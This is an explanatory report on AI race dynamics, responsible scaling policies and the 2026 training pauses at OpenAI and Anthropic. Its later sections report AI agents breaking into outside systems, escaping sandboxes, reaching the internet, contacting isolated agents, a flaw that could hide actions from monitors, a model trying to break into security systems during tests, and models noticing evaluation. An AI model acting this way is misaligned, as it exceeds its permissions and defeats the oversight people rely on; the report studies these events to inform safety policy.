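The effect of openness is less clear in other models. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was lowest when teams didn't know any team's capabilities, including their own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found less risk when states knew one another's capabilities than when each knew only its own. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close may cut their precautions drastically. Neither model lets rivals agree to pace and then check that the others are doing so, which is the main benefit of openness in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

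Their model also covers only the pace of development, not how much firms would spend on safety. The threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a firm can't buy faster safety research or save money by relying on its rival's. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

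### Safety work that makes models more capable

Safety research can affect speed by changing what developers choose to do, but some of it also improves the models directly, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Researchers developed the technique partly for safety, but it helped speed up the race because OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 led competitors to rush out their own chatbots.

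It can be hard to tell progress in safety from progress in capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks measure general capability instead. They combined the results of 12 capability tests, in areas such as mathematics and reasoning, into a single score for each of 26 chat models. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the models' results on those tests. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on the safety benchmarks.

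In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to get better safety scores, and a negative figure means that they tended to get worse ones.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people prefer the answers | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Whether people prefer the answers | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82% |
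| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. By that standard, several safety benchmarks are hardly distinguishable from capability tests. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and note that it may be unintentional.

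Safety benchmarks that track general capability could make risk compensation worse. A developer that mistakes a gain in capability for a gain in safety may feel able to go faster even though its systems are no safer. A regulator that let companies advance once they reached a certain score on such a benchmark would be rewarding them for capability.

However, the correlations show only that more capable models do better on certain tests, which would be true even if nobody had done any safety research, so they don't establish that safety research in general speeds up AI. The results also depend heavily on which measure is used. When Ren and colleagues measured how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, one common score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy and another only 20.1 percent.

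The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may differ for today's agents. More recent work suggests that researchers can improve safety separately from capability. For example, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced all ten of their target faults without significantly weakening the models' general abilities. One of those faults was sycophancy, which grew with capability in the 2024 study, so developers couldn't have relied on stronger models to fix it.

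Companies will adopt a safety method without outside pressure if it also improves their products. But that method won't slow them down. If it advances capability more than it extends what they can build safely, they may end up in more danger than before.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also spread good safety practices, and calls this the "Race to the Top". His main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few do, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

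Attracting talent through precautions would work differently from research that makes recklessness less dangerous, because it reduces what a company gives up by being careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if that talent made up for half the speed a team loses to precautions, two bitter rivals with μ = 1 would take full precautions, and the risk would fall from 50 percent to zero. Halving the danger of skimping on precautions left the risk at 50 percent. Real companies are unlikely to respond so neatly, but the comparison suggests that reducing the speed lost to precautions can be more useful than reducing the danger of skipping them.

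The evidence that the race to the top works is mixed. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, but both companies' risk assessment grades fell in the latest AI Safety Index. The hiring story is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't say which practices spread this way. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

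Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A company in the lead can do more to pull others towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes, but that its record supports the strategy overall. He adds that the company has sometimes given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

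Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies a faster race. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic could then keep much of the benefit from second place while doing less to accelerate the field.

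The value of a careful leader also depends on how much more careful it is than its rivals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless those developers differ a lot from their competitors. This is awkward for the race to the top, a strategy that aims to make other companies more like Anthropic. As the strategy succeeds, the world gains less from having Anthropic in front, and Anthropic has less reason to stay there.

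## What has become of promises to pause when safeguards are not ready?

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a conditional commitment tied to particular levels of capability, in September 2023, and the practice spread to its rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and the main proposals since then would bind all the leading developers together.

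### How a conditional commitment works

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It put its own model at the time, Claude 2, at the second level. The third level, ASL-3, shows the parts of such a commitment:

- The capability threshold describes a dangerous ability. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with a biological weapon, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.
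- The test shows whether a model has crossed the threshold. For self-copying, the line was a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks.
- The required safeguard is what the company must have ready. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that private attackers were unlikely to steal the model. Before release, experts had to try hard to misuse it and find no risk of catastrophe.
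- The consequence is what the company does if the safeguard isn't ready. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures.

Suppose a company will reach a threshold in 12 months, but its safeguards will take 18 months to finish on its current budget. It faces a six-month halt unless it spends more on safety. The threat of a pause therefore encourages safety investment, which shortens or prevents the pause.

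The threat of a pause motivates a company to prepare safeguards sooner only if it expects to carry out the pause. Suppose a month's pause would cost $2 billion, and having the safeguards ready a month sooner would cost $500 million. A company certain to keep its promise would pay to have them ready sooner. If it saw only a 20 percent chance of keeping the promise, the extra spending would save it $400 million on average, which is less than the $500 million cost, so it would be cheaper not to speed up the safeguards.

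### Pauses done right, or a way to avoid one?

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He also thought companies would agree more easily to give up possible future models than to stop work that wasn't yet dangerous. This was a reasonable answer to the Future of Life Institute's letter, which had no explicit test for resuming development.

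Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies, saw them as a compromise. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. It would cover more capable general models, the chips for training them and the research that makes training more efficient. Developers could advance a little whenever it became clear how to do so with negligible catastrophic risk, then stop again. He thought this cycle might last for decades.

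Many people didn't share Karnofsky's views, and he feared that campaigning for a pause might produce a badly designed one. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on what would make it too dangerous, and he hoped such an agreement would make good regulation easier to pass. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

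Under his ideal pause, developers stop until someone shows that the next step is safe, whereas under Anthropic's policy they continue until a test suggests that a model is dangerous. This difference matters mainly when tests don't give clear answers.

Critics soon found gaps in the policies. Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, called them "risk management done wrong", partly because they didn't define how much risk was acceptable. Commenters on Karnofsky's essay complained that Anthropic hadn't said how long a pause would last or what would end it. That seems a little unfair, since Anthropic could resume once it had the missing safeguards. Their criticism of the conditions for stopping was stronger, since several of these depended on expert judgement. One commenter asked whether Karnofsky's financial interests explained why he preferred these policies to an immediate pause.

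Karnofsky saw a risk that governments would treat company policies as sufficient. He thought regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below the threshold. But the commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published frameworks, but Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that no regulation had come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions.

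### Where the promise worked

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. To meet its own standard, it had built classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and a model's answers and block those that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the policy.

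This is probably the best evidence that a conditional commitment can increase safety investment without anyone having to pause. It comes from the company itself, and Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth the effort. But his explanation is believable. Many teams with other priorities had to cooperate, and they did so partly because everyone knew the company had publicly set this goal.

Even then, Anthropic adjusted the standard in the same month it activated the safeguards, narrowing its security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. According to its record of changes, Anthropic had earlier found that some of its tests for dangerous abilities left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, though it judged the resulting risk to be low. If a test underestimates a model's abilities, a developer can miss the point at which it promised to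 pause.

### Why the threat stopped working

The next level, ASL-4, was much harder to meet. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that it might require solving open research problems. The company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protection against theft by states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it nearly as much.

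If no realistic amount of spending can prevent a halt, the threat of one no longer encourages a company to invest in safety and instead gives it a reason to deny that its model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

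The tests left plenty of room for such pressure to affect their results. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully do the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked.

The same problem arose in biology. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are available before such long studies end.

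Anthropic responded to the uncertainty at ASL-3 by adding the safeguards anyway, which it was able to do, but the same caution at ASL-4 would have meant stopping.

### The policy of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a lightly edited version from April, says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

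| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on specific threats | Make a similar argument that covers well-funded attackers too |
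| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that models won't commit such sabotage |
| Automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress | Start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Show that neither states nor the developer's own staff could misuse the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves |

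The middle column lists a good deal of safety investment but no promise to stop if it proves inadequate. Anthropic also promised a public list of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. It didn't weaken any safeguard already in use. Williams and Freund describe the change as a lower starting point, with Anthropic adopting the stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

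Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company alone might be unable to meet the higher standards. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

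The old policy already included an exception for competition. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it removed the promise to pause before it needed the exception.

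One reason Karnofsky gives for not waiting is that he expected nobody to be alarmed if Anthropic invoked the exception, and other companies to learn that they could abandon such promises once they became inconvenient. He may well be right, but invoking it under the second version would also have required Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for action against the danger. The new policy creates no point at which Anthropic would have to do this.

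### How firm was the old promise?

Karnofsky says he never considered a voluntary pause a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, test rules that governments might adopt and build agreement about the risks. Anthropic gave a different impression in 2023, when its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled being told more than a dozen times by Anthropic employees that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

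Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and might encourage other companies to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after studying the new policy, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticised the company for giving up hard commitments but thought it better to admit this than to break them quietly later.

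Admitting that a promise is weak helps anyone who was relying on it, but it doesn't replace the promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic could report publicly that the risk was unacceptably high and release the model anyway, as long as it explained why. It can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

Anthropic may already be close to its threshold for automated research. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data in November. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic's threshold instead concerns overall capability and compares progress with what would happen without significant help from AI, so the estimate doesn't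 show that Anthropic has crossed it, though it does show how hard that could be to determine.

### From dangerous abilities to safety cases

The stronger industry standard in Anthropic's new policy shifts the burden of proof towards developers. Once they crossed a threshold, they would have to argue convincingly for safety, so an inconclusive test would no longer be enough to continue.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. The safety cases Altman described in September 2026 move the decision to before the dangerous model exists. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki goes further and proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models. He also wants them to have red-teamed the safety cases (deliberately looked for flaws in each argument) by the time anyone first uses the models.

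A safety case is only as good as its evidence. Anthropic warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind risk assessments while also being able to deceive people. Developers would then have to consider whether a model had tampered with the evidence for its own safety. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, and the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable. Under a strict rule, developers would have to stop when they could no longer make a convincing safety case, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

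### Pachocki's common limits

In the same essay, Pachocki proposes shared limits on development. Each limit would hold until developers reached a safety milestone, such as developing a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers could then move on to the next limit.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports the natural logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its internal code. The table below converts the main figures back into perplexity. The last column gives the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token, which is a word or part of one.

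| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small changes in log-perplexity can be large improvements, because some of the error in predicting the next token is unavoidable, and nobody knows how much. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, for example, the step from GPT-4 to the mathematics model would have removed about half of the avoidable error, and the step to the last range would remove nearly half of the rest. A limit therefore can't simply fall by the same amount each time.

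Pachocki doesn't know what abilities will appear in that last range. The range is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants the industry to adopt (Exame, 2026). According to The Straits Times, he hasn't proposed a figure for the first limit or a date for it to take effect.

### Can one number cover every laboratory?

David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* appeared the same day as the essay and objected that OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token even if its model predicts the text no better.

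Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 760. One company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their scores are then

760/1,000 = 0.76 and 760/1,300 ≈ 0.58

Under a limit of 0.68, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue. Dividing the error by the text's length in bytes would solve this, because that length doesn't depend on how a company splits the text. Several OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that this adjustment was easy and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet. He thought rivals shouldn't have to explain why a rule proposed in good faith needed changing to be fair.

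Companies would also need a shared test text. Microsoft has already published a directly comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could do so because it had access to OpenAI's test data and divides text the same way. Microsoft's AI chief called this a special case.

Gains from later training are a bigger problem for a perplexity limit, because perplexity does not capture them. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score could therefore have allowed nearly all the progress in between, including reasoning models.

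Zach Stein-Perlman raised further objections in the comments on Manheim's post. He thought a company could probably make a model worse at predicting text with little loss of the abilities it wanted. He also thought the limit could create an overhang, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and someone might steal them. He preferred to limit computing power or delay the use of new models. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that limiting only the initial training stage was insufficient. He wanted all training to stop until developers had agreed on rules.

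### Amodei's proposed law

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposed law, which would apply only to frontier companies. Before training a model or using it internally, these companies would have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

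The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety researchers could use the model in the meantime. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. This is an unusually direct way to combine a pause with safety investment, because it reserves the time when the model can't be used to develop successors for safety research. But unless the agency extended it, the wait would end on schedule even if researchers hadn't learned anything useful.

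The pacing rule would instead depend on results. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power, but he proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves a government agency to set them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests over perplexity but hasn't named a concrete alternative. OpenAI has suggested a measure but no limit, and Amodei's account of how a regulator might enforce a limit doesn't specify what to measure.

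In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the requirements but doubts that risk reports and audits would have much effect by themselves. A company could evade the rules by writing a report that met the formal requirements but revealed little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further. Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams, so there would be no condition under which a company could continue developing it.

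### What would make a promise to pause binding?

A measurable trigger makes it easier to see that a company has broken its promise. It is less useful if the company can meet the target without becoming safer, as it might if the target were a perplexity score. A strong argument for safety is closer to what matters, but people can disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. It matters more that someone other than the developer applies the standard when the standard is vaguer.

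Anthropic has strengthened outside checks since February. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But under the policy, reviewers can only criticise a decision to proceed, whereas regulators could stop it under Amodei's law.

Whether rivals face the same rule probably matters even more, because it was Anthropic's main reason for abandoning the old promise. The company now says it will follow some of its recommendations for the industry if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. The offer is sensible, but it changes nothing if every company makes it and none can check on the others. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary, so it doesn't solve this problem either. Amodei argues for mandatory rules because a single company that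 ignored voluntary ones could endanger the public, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

A company can sometimes keep its promise and still compete at full speed. Anthropic did this when it met its ASL-3 standard, because the safeguards cost it much less than a pause would have. A unilateral commitment therefore seems most useful when the safeguards are difficult but achievable. If nobody knows how to build them, the commitment is in effect a promise to stop, which a company is unlikely to keep while its rivals continue.

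Companies can also rewrite their promises, as Anthropic has done seven times since 2023. If California wins its case against OpenAI, companies will have more reason to keep their public assurances, but also more reason to promise less. Karnofsky says he would have proposed a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how strongly people would object to later changes. Anthropic was already careful with investors. Mowshowitz reports that the company said in its stock market filing that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

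Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. This is another conditional commitment, but Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has met the condition.

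## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their work more than once between July and November 2026. They moved staff to safety and security at around the same time, so the slowdowns are some of the best evidence on how pausing and safety work affect each other in practice. But nearly all the details come from the companies, and they show what people did with the time much more clearly than whether the risk fell.

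### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI began restricting its research soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again in a more limited form, then checked the remaining jobs one at a time.

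On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety policy. The policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

Because of the attack and the Astra results, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs continued, partly to check the new safeguards, as did product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

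Engineers used the time to rebuild the environments where OpenAI trains and tests its models. They isolated model-written programs more strictly and cut riskier jobs off from the internet. They also removed some shared services that an attacker might have exploited.

OpenAI also changed its monitoring, which before July had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a detection. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should stop the job.

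OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first, so some safety research could restart while capability research was still on hold. Gan's model supports this kind of pause, but OpenAI's August post gives no figure for how much computing power safety researchers gained.

The company also moved people. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* quotes Brockman's figure of 25 percent of production engineers redirected to security around August. (Business Today's version of this was a quarter of production engineering projects, which may not be quite the same thing.)

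On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released Astra, which Brockman called a "generational leap", according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

The run OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, so the dates don't mean that the company finished a delayed model in under a week. The first version only needed its safeguards to be judged good enough for release.

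### The pause in September

On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the defences upgraded after the July attack had proved insufficient.

OpenAI stopped training and internally using its most capable models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

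This time OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack the repaired defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They used these to leave their sandboxes (isolated test environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had fixed it in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version.

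Before it restarted, OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It also stopped giving models internet access during frontier training. Supporters of a pause could cite this as a good use of one. The work didn't require a stronger model, and searching for flaws would have been more dangerous during a large training run in the same systems.

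OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders had to take the company's word for them.

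### The release OpenAI called off

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to OpenAI researchers' safety concerns and says the company had to weigh the model's greater capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. One of OpenAI's tests, based on the July attack, gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in 56 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. In a test of attempts to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for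 GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures are poor evidence that the August pause worked. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to several long-running projects, including changes to the earliest stage of training, which must have begun well before the pause. In the tests Rodriguez describes, Astra also detected about half the time that it was being tested. Whatever OpenAI had learned by 1 September wasn't enough to make the next version ready for release on schedule.

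In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time. OpenAI continued to release other models. It announced GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page.

### Anthropic's summer slowdown

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause too.

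Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. The pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic also halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside organisations. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was probably under way, or had just ended, when Anthropic gave its assurance about safeguards.

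Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how the company reassigned its staff:

- About 150 product engineers joined the teams responsible for security, reliability and privacy.
- Researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, took on safeguard and security work.
- Product teams stopped developing new features.

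Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could go back to its old work. This seems better than a fixed date, because a team couldn't return just by waiting. It also gave people who wanted to return to their products a reason to finish quickly, and perhaps to apply the criteria leniently.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's second slowdown, the pretraining delay it announced on 30 November, is unusual because no incident preceded it, at least by Amodei's account. He described the delay from November to January as meeting a higher standard of safety.

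Other events may still have influenced the decision. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's speed only weeks before. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, also notes that the announcement came a day after reports of an Anthropic paper on how its models could break encryption. Anthropic said the paper had no real-world consequences.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the safety work in detail. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Most of the first group came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Unlike the summer's product engineers, who had mostly been building features for customers, these employees had been making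 models more capable, so reassigning them would slow frontier development even if the company hadn't postponed anything.

Anthropic also set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and began replacing outside software with its own, written with Claude's help. Before adopting a major algorithmic improvement, it now assesses whether the change would make models less safe or harder to monitor.

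The company waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop its successors. It says it may lengthen the wait later.

The wait will probably slow research by much less than two weeks per model, because capability researchers can keep using the previous model. For example, if the new model would make them 20 percent faster, they would lose about two or three days' work.

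While pretraining is delayed, Anthropic has also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

### Did the companies delay training, releases or both?

ABC News reported that Anthropic had announced a delay in training, while Scripps News led with a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Rojas describes both, and says the release pause would last until Anthropic improved its misuse classifiers. Rojas adds that Anthropic had limited internal use of one model until it could do more testing.

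So the reports describe different restrictions mentioned in the same essay. Neither Rojas nor Scripps News gives a date for the release pause, but Anthropic released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The pause may have ended by then, or it may have applied to a different model.

The same confusion arises with OpenAI, because a company can stop one stage of a model's development while continuing the others. The table shows each stage separately.

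| Slowdown | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Testing and internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to early September | No halt reported | Two weeks for the latest models, longer for the largest run | Restricted in research clusters, then restored job by job | Astra delayed until 3 September |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Unclear | Stopped for 11 days | Stopped for 11 days | GPT-6.1 Astra held back |
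| Anthropic, summer | Some researchers moved to safety work | Higher-risk environments stopped for several weeks | External cyber evaluations stopped | New product features on hold |
| Anthropic, autumn | Next model delayed until at least January | Smaller-scale research continued | One frontier model restricted | Paused until misuse classifiers improved |

The November releases show that neither company had halted everything, but they are consistent with real training delays, because models released in November had already been trained. Anthropic's pretraining delay will affect customers only when the next generation arrives.

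### What did the slowdowns cost?

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic referred to "costly delays", and neither company gave a figure alongside these phrases.

Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the two weeks of lost training and the work that a quarter of the production engineers would otherwise have done.

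The lost time probably matters more. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leads in AI are short. By his estimate, a top American company is usually ahead of its closest American competitor by a few months at most, and its lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. On those figures, Anthropic has more to fear from American competitors than from Chinese ones, and an American law could slow the American competitors down too.

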